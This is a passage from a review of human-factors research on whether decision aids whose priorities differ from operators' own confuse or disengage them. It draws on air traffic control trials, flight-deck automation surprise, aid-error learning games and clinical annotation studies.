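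Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six scenarios six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled the routine traffic and gave advice on conflicts. Two of the earlier conflicts, A and B, each came up nine times. Personal advice was based on that controller's own solutions, and group advice came from a model of the whole group. The "optimal" adviser used no controllers' data and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible from their planned paths. The researchers combined each kind of advice with three amounts of explanation: the advised heading alone, the heading plus the conflict zones around the aircraft, or both of these plus a written explanation that included the separation the adviser was aiming for.

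Controllers had more choice than in MUFASA. They could adjust the advised heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level, and in Sweden they could also reject the advice outright. The researchers could therefore see whether and how far controllers departed from an advisory.

| Trial and conflict | Which advice controllers agreed with more | Average change controllers made to the advised separation |
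|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimal, over personal and group | Optimal 0.54 nautical miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimal, over group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimal 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group, over optimal | Significantly larger for optimal than for the other two |

Personal advice received significantly more agreement than optimal advice in one case out of four, and significantly less in another. The figures for separation on conflict A in Sweden also favoured personal advice, and the overall test was significant (p = 0.046), but no single pair of advisers differed significantly. The clear gain in speed found in MUFASA did not reappear either. The kind of advice affected response time only on conflict A in Sweden, where controllers responded to personal advice faster than to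 group advice.

Westin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their study demonstrated that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable and easier to work with. This claim is too strong for their results, and their own discussion begins by acknowledging that the effects were inconsistent.

The researchers reasonably attribute the inconsistency to personal advice that was often not closely tailored to the controller. They had planned to train a neural network for each controller, but there was too little data for it to learn reliably. Instead, they built the advice themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions, with only six examples of each conflict. A few controllers did the same thing every time, but most varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much separation they achieved.

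Six examples may be too few to identify the preference of a controller whose choices vary. Suppose a controller turns aircraft A in 60 per cent of conflicts of a certain kind and aircraft B in the other 40 per cent. In six attempts, there is an 18 per cent chance that the controller turns B more often and a 28 per cent chance of a tie, so the researchers would fail to identify the controller's real preference almost half the time.

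The controllers' own ratings fit this explanation. For conflict A in Italy, they rated the optimal advice as closer to what they would have done than the advice based on their own solutions, and they also preferred the optimal advice. If matching is defined as perceived similarity, matching advice generally did well in Sweden too. But controllers rated similarity and agreement during the same pause, just after responding to the advisory, and someone who likes a solution may readily say that they would have thought of it. Even if perceived similarity does drive acceptance, that supports personalisation only if designers can build a personal model that controllers recognise as their own more reliably than they recognise a fixed one.

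The amount of explanation had no significant main effect, and where there was a pattern, more explanation tended to make responses worse. Westin and colleagues suggest that once controllers could see the adviser's target separation, they could also see that it was not what they wanted.

### The distance each controller prefers

The most informative MAHALO results concerned separation, the distance controllers keep between aircraft. The researchers noticed that controllers' preferred separations tended to fall into two clusters. They split each trial's controllers in half by how close their usual separation was to the distance the optimal adviser aimed for, and compared how the two halves responded to its advice.

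Controllers whose own preference was closer to the advice generally responded better to it. For conflict B with the fullest explanation, the median change to the advised separation in Italy was zero among the closer half of controllers and 2.57 nautical miles among the other half. In Sweden, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles.

These comparisons are exploratory, and the groups had only seven or nine people each. Seven measures, three amounts of explanation and four cases allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Westin and colleagues report eleven significant differences, ten of which favour the group whose preference was closer to the advice. The measures overlap, so the eleven are not independent, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them. The exception was conflict A in Italy with the least explanation, where controllers whose preference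 was further from the advice agreed with it more.

Preferred separation is also the closest MAHALO came to measuring a weight. A controller who aims for 10 miles where 5 would be legal puts less weight on the detour than one who aims for 7. This difference is much easier to detect than a complete personal style, because every solved conflict gives a measurement in miles, whichever aircraft the controller turned. Westin and colleagues suggest an adviser that optimises within limits and lets controllers set parameters such as preferred separation themselves. Nobody in the MAHALO trials used such an adviser, so its benefits are still a prediction.

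Research on personalized advice continues. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, starts from the worldwide shortage of controllers and the resulting high workload. The MAHALO results give little reason to expect that advice matched to a controller's own way of deciding will relieve that workload. Controllers' workload ratings differed overall between the kinds of advice only for conflict B in Italy, and even there no two kinds differed significantly.

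### Shoppers with an agent that shares their weights

In *Should recommendation agents think like people?*, Aksoy, Bloom, Lurie and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of weights more directly. They ran two online shopping experiments with recommendation agents, programs that rank products for a customer. The experiments examined whether the agent gave product attributes the same weights as the customer, and whether the customer thought the agent used a similar strategy. Either kind of similarity helped people make better choices. When an agent was similar in neither way, customers did no better than with a randomly ordered list, and sometimes did worse.

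A carefully ranked list can be worse than a random one. Suppose a customer wants the lightest laptop and the agent ranks laptops from cheapest to most expensive. If cheap laptops tend to be heavy, the lightest ones are near the bottom of the list. A random order would put some of them near the top.

This is better evidence about weights than MUFASA or MAHALO provides, and it measured the quality of the choice, not just whether the advice was accepted. But it applies only partly to controllers. A good purchase is largely one that suits the buyer's own preferences, so an agent whose weights differ from the buyer's is almost certain to give worse advice. A controller's preferences don't determine whether two aircraft are safely apart or how much fuel a detour burns. An aid that weighs fuel more heavily than the controller does might give advice that is worse by the controller's standards but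 better by the airline's.

Similarity also increased acceptance of advice in a field experiment reported in *The Impact of Behavioral Similarity on DSS Advice Acceptance*. The decision support system (DSS) behaved similarly to its user, and the decisions were complex and only partly structured. Like MUFASA, the experiment tested similarity in behaviour rather than in weights.

### Aids that make human mistakes

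An aid can also make mistakes similar to those people make. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi studied this in online experiments with 901 people (*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*). Participants judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, from a profile whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or from a summary of a speed date whether one person wanted to see the other again.

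The researchers first asked about 100 people per task to judge 50 cases, to find out which ones people usually get wrong. They then built artificial aids by taking the correct answers and changing some of them. One kind was wrong only on the cases people find hardest, another only on the cases people find easiest, and a third on random cases. The researchers compared the three kinds at two levels of accuracy, first matching the majority vote of the people they had tested and then fixed at 84 per cent. All three were equally accurate within each comparison.

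Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and then gave a final answer. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid had been right, so they could form an idea of how the aid behaved. For the next 25, they received no feedback but gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

People considered the aids with human-like errors more useful, accurate and predictable, although they were no more accurate than the others. When an aid disagreed with them, people were also more likely to change their answer if its errors were human-like. But the aids whose errors were not human-like led to more changed answers overall, because they disagreed with people more often. As an invented example, if an aid disagrees with people in 10 cases out of 100 and they change their answer in 40 per cent of those, 4 answers change. If another aid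 disagrees in 30 cases and people change their answer in only 30 per cent of those, 9 answers change.

Aids whose errors differ from the person's can also raise or lower accuracy more. Suppose a person and an aid are each right in 76 per cent of cases. If they make exactly the same mistakes, their joint decisions will be right 76 per cent of the time, whichever prevails. If their mistakes never coincide, at least one of them is right in every case, so a person who always knew when to take the advice would always be right, while a person who chose the wrong answer whenever the two disagreed would be right 52 per cent of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that aids with different errors improved people's accuracy slightly more than aids with similar ones, but fell much further short of the improvement possible, because people were less willing to be persuaded by them.

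Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) found a similar result for influence in moral decisions. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, they gave participants dilemmas about who should receive a kidney, with recommendations from an AI system whose values were either similar to or different from the participants' own. The system with different values influenced participants' decisions more overall. It is harder to judge whether this influence improved the decisions, because the dilemmas have no correct answer.

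### How much of this applies to experts?

Controllers have a practised method for making their decisions, unlike most people who judge a stranger's age or likelihood of reoffending, and this might make them more sensitive to a mismatch. Westin expected conformance to matter mainly to experts for this reason. His review of research on trust is consistent with this. People tend to rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and professionals in their own field probably trust themselves more than do the students who take part in most of these studies. But expertise does not guarantee a preference for one's own way. Westin's five experienced approach controllers accepted almost everything, and MAHALO's veterans preferred the optimal adviser on one conflict.

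Whether advice arrives before or after a person decides also matters. In the experiments of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people committed to an answer before seeing the advice, so accepting opposing advice meant changing their minds. Westin timed his advisories so that controllers would see them before deciding. A controller who accepts an unfamiliar turn at that point may do so to avoid the effort of thinking of another, rather than because the aid's solution seems better.

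The finding about overall influence is the most likely to carry over, since it follows mainly from how often an aid and its user disagree. In MUFASA, controllers who accepted their own solutions mostly did what they had done before, if a little sooner, but when they accepted 145 of their colleagues' solutions, they did something different from what they had done the first time. Colleagues' solutions therefore probably changed more decisions, even though controllers accepted them less often. The experiment cannot show whether those changes were improvements, because every solution was safe and the researchers did not score them for efficiency.

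## How does a mismatch confuse an operator?

Operators usually have some idea of what an aid will recommend before it does so. A controller who has watched two aircraft converge may already plan to turn one behind the other, and will expect the aid to recommend the same. If the aid recommends turning the other aircraft, the controller has to work out why. The aid may be wrong, or the controller may have missed something, such as a third aircraft in the way. It is also possible that both solutions are sound, and the aid ranks them differently because its designers gave more weight to saving fuel than to reducing the controller's monitoring.

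The right response depends on why the advisory differs from the controller's own solution. If the advisory is wrong, the controller should reject it and be wary of the next one like it. If the controller has missed something, they need to look at the traffic again before acting. If both solutions are sound, either will do. But the advisory ("turn B left by 15 degrees") reads the same in every case, so a controller who sees nothing else cannot tell which response is right.

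Operators who have no expectation, or who see only what they expect, will not be confused, but they may be worse off than confused operators. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite positioning signal. The navigation system kept estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and the electronic chart showed the ship on course. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, despite lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground. Lee and Seppelt also argue that people who only monitor automation can lose the working knowledge they need to predict what it should do.

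### What does a disagreement tell the operator?

Suppose an operator and a decision aid each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether two aircraft will come closer than the permitted minimum. The operator is right 85 per cent of the time and the aid 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, meaning that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. In 100 cases, the average results are as follows.

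| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 76.5 | 8.5 |
| Operator wrong | 13.5 | 1.5 |

The aid and the operator disagree in 22 cases (13.5 plus 8.5), and the aid is right in 13.5 of these, or about 61 per cent. An operator who knows nothing else about a case should therefore favour the aid when they disagree, but only slightly, since the aid will be wrong almost four times in ten. When they agree, they are right about 98 per cent of the time.

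This reasoning works because the question has one correct answer, so every disagreement involves an error. Whether the controller should turn one of the aircraft immediately also has only one acceptable answer in some cases. In others, acting now and waiting are both safe, and the choice depends on how much the controller minds having to keep watching the pair.

If there are 18 disagreements of this second kind for every 22 that come from errors, the operator is wrong in 13.5 of the 40 (34 per cent), the aid is wrong in 8.5 (21 per cent), and neither is wrong in 18 (45 per cent). An operator who still assumes they are wrong in 61 per cent of disagreements will often look for a mistake they have not made. One who always defers to the aid will correct 13.5 errors, introduce 8.5 new ones, and give up a good solution 18 times.

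Experience may not teach the operator to tell the two kinds of mismatch apart. If a controller follows the aid and the aircraft pass safely, the controller can't tell from that outcome whether their own solution was wrong or both solutions were safe.

Checking the advice can resolve the doubt, but the situation continues to develop while the operator checks. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this trade-off in a proposed form of air traffic control in which pilots would keep their own aircraft separated and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They took working controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents under the proposed rules. Controllers who stepped in early added to their own workload and found the decision hard to justify, while those who waited for more evidence had to take over a situation that might already be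 deteriorating. Dekker and Woods say that software that flags problems doesn't remove this trade-off, because its threshold is typically set so that it alerts controllers either too early or too late.

They also cite a 1976 report on steel plants that had recently introduced automatic process control. Supervisors could see little of what the system was doing and did not know how their actions would interact with its automatic corrections, so they often let problems escalate instead of intervening.

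### Surprises on the flight deck

Researchers have studied this kind of confusion most closely in airliner cockpits. They call it automation surprise, which occurs when the crew expects the automation to do one thing and it does another. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) investigated it in pilots using the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. This system can fly the aircraft along a route and height profile the pilots have entered. It has many modes, and it sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot.

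Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe in detail times when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. Because so few replied, the accounts are better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often. In one account, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but did not change the cruising altitude stored in the system. When they reached the point where descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they tried to find out why. After they started the descent themselves, the system took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

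The system was following an instruction that the crew had forgotten was still in force, and nothing had malfunctioned. Sarter and Woods quote the researcher Earl Wiener, who found that the three most common questions in highly automated cockpits were what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. A confused user of a decision aid cannot answer the second and third of these questions.

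In another 28 reports, the system changed mode without a command from the pilot. Most often, the pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the aircraft outside its target speed range, and the system switched to a mode that protected the speed. The rate could then change dramatically. These reports come closest to a difference in weights, since the pilot had asked for a particular rate and the designers had given priority to speed. But a pilot who knew the rule would probably agree with it, so the surprise came from not knowing the rule or not noticing that it had taken effect.

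Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots, 14 experienced on the aircraft and six finishing their training on it, in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fewer than six had difficulty with any one routine task, such as changing a route. Unusual situations were much harder. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it believed it was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

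The last pilot shows why correct performance is poor evidence of understanding. Sarter and Woods found more generally that pilots could make the system work with familiar "recipes" without being able to explain why they worked. An operator who uses a decision aid this way may have no difficulty until the aid gives unfamiliar advice.

These studies only partly support the claim that mismatch confuses people. A flight management system carries out instructions rather than giving advice, and the pilots were mainly confused about how it worked. Few of their reports suggest that they disagreed with its priorities.

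### Learning when an aid fails

A user who knows when an aid tends to be wrong can do better than one who relies on its average accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies how people learn an aid's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

They recruited online workers, 25 for each version of the experiment, to play a game set on an assembly line. In each round, a worker saw an object and a recommendation from an aid called Marvin on whether the object was defective. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. The worker could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the labels "defective" and "not defective" by an arbitrary rule, so workers could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin,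 not by becoming good at inspecting objects.

At these stakes, accepting leads to a gain on average only if Marvin is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Someone who accepted everything from an aid that was right exactly 80 per cent of the time would earn nothing on average.

Workers did learn. In one version, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue circles before eventually learning to override those too. The worker realised that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake on a small red circle. Most of the wrong decisions came before about round 45.

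Simple error boundaries were easier to learn than complicated ones, and workers generally did worse when objects had more features that might matter. Workers had the most trouble with inconsistent errors. They still improved over time if, for example, Marvin was wrong on only some of the small circles and never on anything else. But when it was wrong on 85 per cent of objects inside the boundary and 15 per cent of those outside, the proportion of workers making the better choice stayed close to half.

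Workers in this last version may have been cautious as well as confused. Outside the boundary, accepting Marvin's advice would have earned them an average of only 1 cent a round, compared with 4 cents when the boundary was clean, and they still risked losing 16 cents. The researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who were not taking the game seriously, which probably made learning look easier than it was.

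Bansal and colleagues explain why errors that follow a rule can still look random to the user. If the aid uses information the user cannot see, or divides cases differently, cases that differ for the aid will look the same to the user. Different weights could plausibly have a similar effect. An aid that gives fuel a high weight may recommend different turns for two conflicts that look alike to a controller who is thinking about monitoring. The controller would also have less feedback to learn from than the workers did, because no message after each conflict reports whether the advice was right.

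### When an update breaks what users have learned

A user who has learned when an aid makes mistakes may have to relearn this when the software changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) summarises another experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which Marvin was initially right 80 per cent of the time and some workers later received an updated version. Joint results improved when the update introduced no errors in cases where workers had learned to trust Marvin, but worsened when it introduced such errors, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

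A calculation with the stakes from the first game shows how this can happen. A worker who knew exactly which 80 objects in every 100 Marvin gets right could accept its advice on those, press "compute" for the other 20, and earn 320 cents. Suppose an update then raised Marvin's accuracy to 90 per cent by correcting 18 of the 20 old errors and introducing 8 new ones. If the worker carried on as before, 72 of the 80 accepted recommendations would be right and 8 would be wrong. The worker would earn 160 cents, half as much as before, even though Marvin made half as many errors.

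If the update had corrected 10 of the old errors and introduced none, Marvin would also have been right 90 per cent of the time. The worker would still have earned 320 cents without changing anything, and up to 360 after learning which cases Marvin now got right. Bansal and colleagues measure what they call backward compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version still gets right. It is 90 per cent for the first update and 100 per cent for the second. They propose that when developers retrain a model, they penalise new errors on cases the old version got right, though this may slightly lower accuracy.

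Pilots have had similar trouble outside the laboratory. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software, which required different formats and procedures for entering some of the same data. Pilots sent in 54 reports of the system rejecting their entries, often when they were short of time, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help them find the right format. In some cases this contributed to the aircraft leaving its assigned altitude.

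The measure of backward compatibility does not capture some surprising changes when several answers are acceptable. For example, if a new version of a conflict-solving aid gives more weight to fuel, it may recommend turning aircraft B where the old version recommended turning aircraft A. Both turns are safe, so the update would count as fully compatible, but the new advice would surprise controllers who had learned to predict the old advice.

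### Do explanations cure the confusion?

Explaining the advice can reduce confusion only if the explanation addresses what the operator is unsure about. Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that some explanations describe how a system works but not when it will fail. They added that studying an explanation can take as long as solving the problem from scratch, which is a serious drawback for a controller with only seconds to respond.

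Developers could instead tell users directly where an aid does well or badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test an aid on different groups of cases and give users short descriptions of how it performs on each. Being told that Marvin is always wrong about small circles could have saved that worker many rounds of trial and error. Developers would first have to discover such patterns, and they would need to rewrite the descriptions after each update.

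Describing the aid's errors would not help when the aid and the operator weight factors differently, because the aid's advice in those cases is not an error. The operator needs to see what the advice was meant to achieve. In the earlier example of two radar contacts, the aid gave contact A 6.8 points, 5.4 of them for its speed. An officer who saw those figures would immediately understand why the aid had put A first. The officer would also see that the aid gave speed three times the weight they did, and would probably still choose B.

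The explanation would have removed the officer's confusion without changing the decision. It would count as a failure in a study that measured only how often operators accepted advice. Westin and colleagues suggested that fuller explanations may simply have exposed a disagreement in the MAHALO trials too.

Higher acceptance also does not prove that an explanation has worked. The operator who is right 85 per cent of the time and the aid that is right 90 per cent of the time disagree in 22 cases out of 100. If the operator switches to the aid's answer in half of those cases, regardless of which is right, the final decisions will be right 87.5 per cent of the time. An explanation that raises switching to 70 per cent, whether the aid is right or wrong, increases this to only 88.5 per cent. But if the operator switches in 70 per cent of the disagreements where the aid is right and only 30 per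 cent of those where it is wrong, the final decisions will be right 91.9 per cent of the time, which is better than the aid alone. To tell these two kinds of explanation apart, researchers need to include some wrong advice and record acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. MUFASA could not have done this, because all its advisories were safe.

### How have researchers measured confusion?

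The most direct measurements come from asking people to explain what the automation did. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written descriptions of events in which a properly working system had behaved unexpectedly, and asked them to list as many possible causes as they could. Each pilot received three of the five events, always including one about a turn after take-off. The researchers analysed 178 questionnaires.

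| What the aircraft did | Pilots who gave only sound explanations | Pilots who gave no sound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overshot the line of the runway after a sharp turn towards it | 83% | 9% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% | 42% |
| Flew straight on after the pilot selected a turn just after take-off | 48% | 32% |
| Did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% | 58% |
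| Missed the height limits on a programmed descent | 21% | 61% |

Pilots did best on the overshoot. Mauro and colleagues point out that a pilot flying by hand would face the same problem, because an aircraft that approaches the line too fast and at too sharp an angle cannot turn in time. The other events depended on rules or calculations inside the system that have no equivalent in manual flying. This fits Westin's expectation that people find automation easier to understand when it behaves as they do. However, the overshoot was also the simplest of the five events, so its simplicity could also explain why pilots did best on it.

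The captains had been flying for an average of almost 23 years and the first officers for about seven, but neither rank, years of flying nor hours in automated aircraft was a detectable predictor of how well they explained the events. Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations. In a real cockpit, pilots would have less time to think than they did with a questionnaire, but they would have instruments to consult.

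The other part of confusion is being unable to predict what comes next. Sarter and Woods tested this by asking their 20 pilots which two mode indications would appear on the display during take-off. Five pilots named both, twelve named one, and three named neither.

Research on decision aids has mostly relied on less direct signs of confusion. The scores in Bansal and colleagues' game show whether people have learned when to trust an aid, but a low score can come from caution as well as confusion. The response times in MUFASA are ambiguous in the same way. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on how people come to understand an AI system's behaviour, even the effects of different patterns of error have received little attention.

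None of these studies measured whether sound advice confuses operators when it weighs goals differently than they do. Researchers could test this directly by asking controllers to predict each advisory before it appears and explain it afterwards. Some advisories would be wrong, and others would be safe but give more weight to fuel than the controller does. If mismatch itself causes confusion, controllers should often mistake the safe advisories for wrong ones.

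## Does a mismatch make operators disengage?

Disengaged operators, unlike confused ones, have stopped trying to work out what the aid is doing. Some ignore it. Others open its recommendation only because a procedure requires it, then do what they had already decided to do. Still others accept its advice without examining it, which in practice leaves the decision to the aid.

These behaviours are hard to identify from records of use, because an attentive operator can leave the same record.

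| Behaviour | What the record typically shows | Attentive behaviour that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the aid | Unopened recommendations and alerts that lapse | Noticing the alert and checking it on another screen |
| Using it for form's sake | Recommendations opened briefly or after the decision, with no effect on it | Considering the advice and having good reason to keep to the original plan |
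| Accepting advice unexamined | Quick acceptance, at similar rates for right and wrong advice | Having already reached the same answer |

The agreement rate between operators and aids is especially uninformative. In the earlier example, the operator is right 85 per cent of the time and the aid 90 per cent, and their answers to yes-or-no questions match in 78 cases out of 100 even if the operator never looks at the aid.

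Including some wrong advice can show whether operators accept advice without examining it, and whether an explanation works. But this test doesn't help when the advice is sound and the aid just weighs factors differently from the operator, because accepting that advice is not a mistake. Researchers then need to know what the operator did before answering, such as which information they looked at and which alternatives they tried.

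### Pilots who started from a computer's route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four simulated flights with storms on or near the planned route. The pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, thought aloud as they decided what to do.

Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool. All three let pilots draw a route on a map by clicking navigation points in sequence, and the computer calculated the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. Ten pilots had only this drawing tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer displayed a route as soon as the problem appeared, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain. These pilots could still request or draw other routes.

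The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one general direction, such as both north and south of a storm.

| Flight | Drawing only | Route on request | Route shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

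On the Portland flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took the one it recommended. Of the ten who drew their own routes, only two chose that one, and six stayed further from the storm.

Layton and colleagues traced this difference to a single choice. Pilots who drew their own routes had to decide at each navigation point where to go next. At one point, the shorter option passed close to the storm's forecast position. Pilots who zoomed in to make this choice saw how close it was, considered that the forecast might be wrong, and continued further before turning. Most pilots with a computed route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. The researchers admit they had not foreseen this result, because they too had thought too little about the uncertainty in the forecast.

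The computer planned as though every forecast were correct, whereas the possibility of a wrong forecast mattered to most of the pilots who drew their own routes. There is little sign that the other pilots noticed this mismatch, and an aid can't conflict with an operator's view on a question the operator hasn't yet considered.

Taking the computer's route also had benefits. On the Oakland flight, strong headwinds made the southern route slower, and 19 of the 20 pilots with access to a computed route went north. Four of the ten who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three of the ten had not looked at the winds.

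The researchers chose the Cheyenne flight because the computer's automatic advice for it was poor. With no turbulence or rain allowed, the computer recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. A western route was better, and the computer recommended it if pilots allowed light turbulence and rain. One pilot in the drawing group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the group that could request a route and four in the group that saw one immediately.

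At least three of those four pilots did more than accept what was on the screen, because nine of the ten pilots in their group worked out routes in more than one direction. Several of the ten produced a western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes towards the end. They then went back to the eastern route without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it grew. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

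An early recommendation can therefore influence even a decision that the operator puts effort into. These pilots looked harder for faults in their own alternative than in the route they had started with. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this, because it does not explain which part of the pilots' reasoning changed.

However, the count of nine may overstate how much they explored. They began with an eastern route already on the screen, so adding one western route of their own may have been enough to count as exploring two directions. Pilots in the drawing group had to draw both routes themselves.

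On the Albuquerque flight, the recommended northern route used slightly less fuel but broke a common rule among pilots to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. The mismatch was easy to notice. Nine of the ten pilots who saw the route at once explored more than one direction, and seven of them went north, compared with five in each of the other groups. Ten pilots, a third of the total, went south, judging that a lower risk of meeting the storm was worth the extra fuel and time. Six of these ten had access to a computed route, and the two the researchers describe in detail had both checked the computer's northern route before choosing the southern one.

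This is hard to compare with the Portland flight, where nobody in the same group explored a second direction, because the pilots took all four flights in the same order and so had more practice by the last one. The Portland storm also had a more obvious way round.

Some of the differences between groups are also less certain than they sound. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account of the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots out of ten and one out of ten, a difference with a p-value of about 0.3 on a standard exact test. The evidence is much stronger that pilots with a computed route usually took it on the Portland flight (p < 0.004).

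The experiment also doesn't show that receiving a route early matters more than being able to ask for one. The same number of people in each of those two groups took the computer's route on the Portland flight, and the numbers differed by only one on the Cheyenne flight. A further report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993), describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan flights. That experiment examined when computed routes help or harm dispatchers' planning.

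### Clinicians who started from partly completed notes

The pilots and their tool gave different weight to the chance that a forecast was wrong. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) found reduced effort in a task where such differences mattered little. Its 18 participants marked every medical term in a set of hospital notes and matched each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. This requires medical knowledge because, for example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. The researchers call the participants clinicians and domain experts, but only four had finished medical school, and the others were third- and fourth-year students.

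At first, participants chose which terms to mark. In two of the three groups, the software then suggested ten entries for each term, and participants could search for others. They learned when to rely on the software. They searched further only 17 per cent of the time when the right entry was on the list, but more than 80 per cent of the time when the term was one on which the software usually failed.

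For one group, the researchers also removed some correct answers that the software would normally have found. Participants searched further in 73 per cent of these cases. They found and correctly matched only 53 per cent of the terms, compared with 76 per cent in the other groups. They seem to have been less careful where experience had taught them to expect a good list.

The larger change came in a second round, when the software marked 76 per cent of the terms in advance and left participants to find the rest. The median participant with a pre-marked note found 58 per cent of the remaining terms, while the median participant who started with an unmarked note found 74 per cent of them. Compared with the first round, the share of such terms found fell by an average of 12 per cent among participants with pre-marked notes and rose by 4 per cent among the others.

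Only three people worked without pre-marked terms in the second round, so the direct comparison between groups is weak. The comparison with each person's earlier work is more convincing (p = 0.01 for the difference between the two patterns).

Participants still marked slightly more terms overall when the notes were pre-marked. Based on the medians, a participant with pre-marked notes would find roughly 28 more of the terms the software had labelled correctly and about 17 fewer of those it had missed, out of 449 terms in total. That may be worthwhile for someone who needs the most complete set of notes today, but if developers will use the notes to train the next version of the software, the terms it missed are the most valuable ones.

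Participants did not notice the change. In their final surveys, all of them said the pre-marked terms had made the others easier to find. One reported double-checking for parts the software had not marked, although the share of unmarked terms this person found had fallen from 63 to 37 per cent. The size of the drop was unrelated to how well participants had done in the first round.

The drop may partly reflect participants misunderstanding the task rather than losing interest in it. It was greatest for compound terms. Everyone without pre-marked notes marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the right ventricle of the heart, but fewer than half of those with pre-marked notes did. If the software had already marked part of a phrase, participants may have thought that the phrase was finished or that the longer version did not need marking.

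Participants were more critical of the suggestions themselves. They accepted more than 99 per cent of entirely correct suggestions, while the median participant accepted 17 per cent of wrong labels unchanged, with individuals ranging from 8 to 58 per cent. They were less critical of text that should not have been marked at all. When the researchers added some wrongly marked text to one group's notes, that group left about a third of it in place. These extra errors did not make the group noticeably more suspicious of wrong labels elsewhere.

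### Scientists and forecasters

The pilots and clinicians all used their tools, at least during the experiments. In ordinary work, people may never start using an aid, for reasons unrelated to how it reaches a decision.

In *It is there, and you need it*, Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024) interviewed five software developers and five scientists at a large research centre. The scientists, all doctoral students, had more data than they could process by hand and needed the centre's AI software to analyse it. They struggled to install the software and type the commands that ran it, and the instructions were often unclear or out of date. One scientist called installation "absolute hell". Another had unused data full of biological information. The developers had assumed that scientists would know more about computing, or that somebody in each team would help the others.

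Scientists at this centre wanted the tool but did not use it, and a record of use would look the same if they had tried it and rejected its priorities. The interviews were few and all from one organisation, but they are enough to show that non-use is poor evidence of a mismatch.

Simkute and colleagues also cite a case in which the tool did seem to conflict with how experts work. In their summary of a 2007 article by Neil Stuart, David Schultz and Gary Klein on the psychology of expert weather forecasters, experienced forecasters felt that automation made them passive and less adaptive, and cut them off from their preferred way of analysing data. This is closer to the claim that mismatch causes disengagement, since the forecasters objected to how they had to work as well as to the quality of the output.

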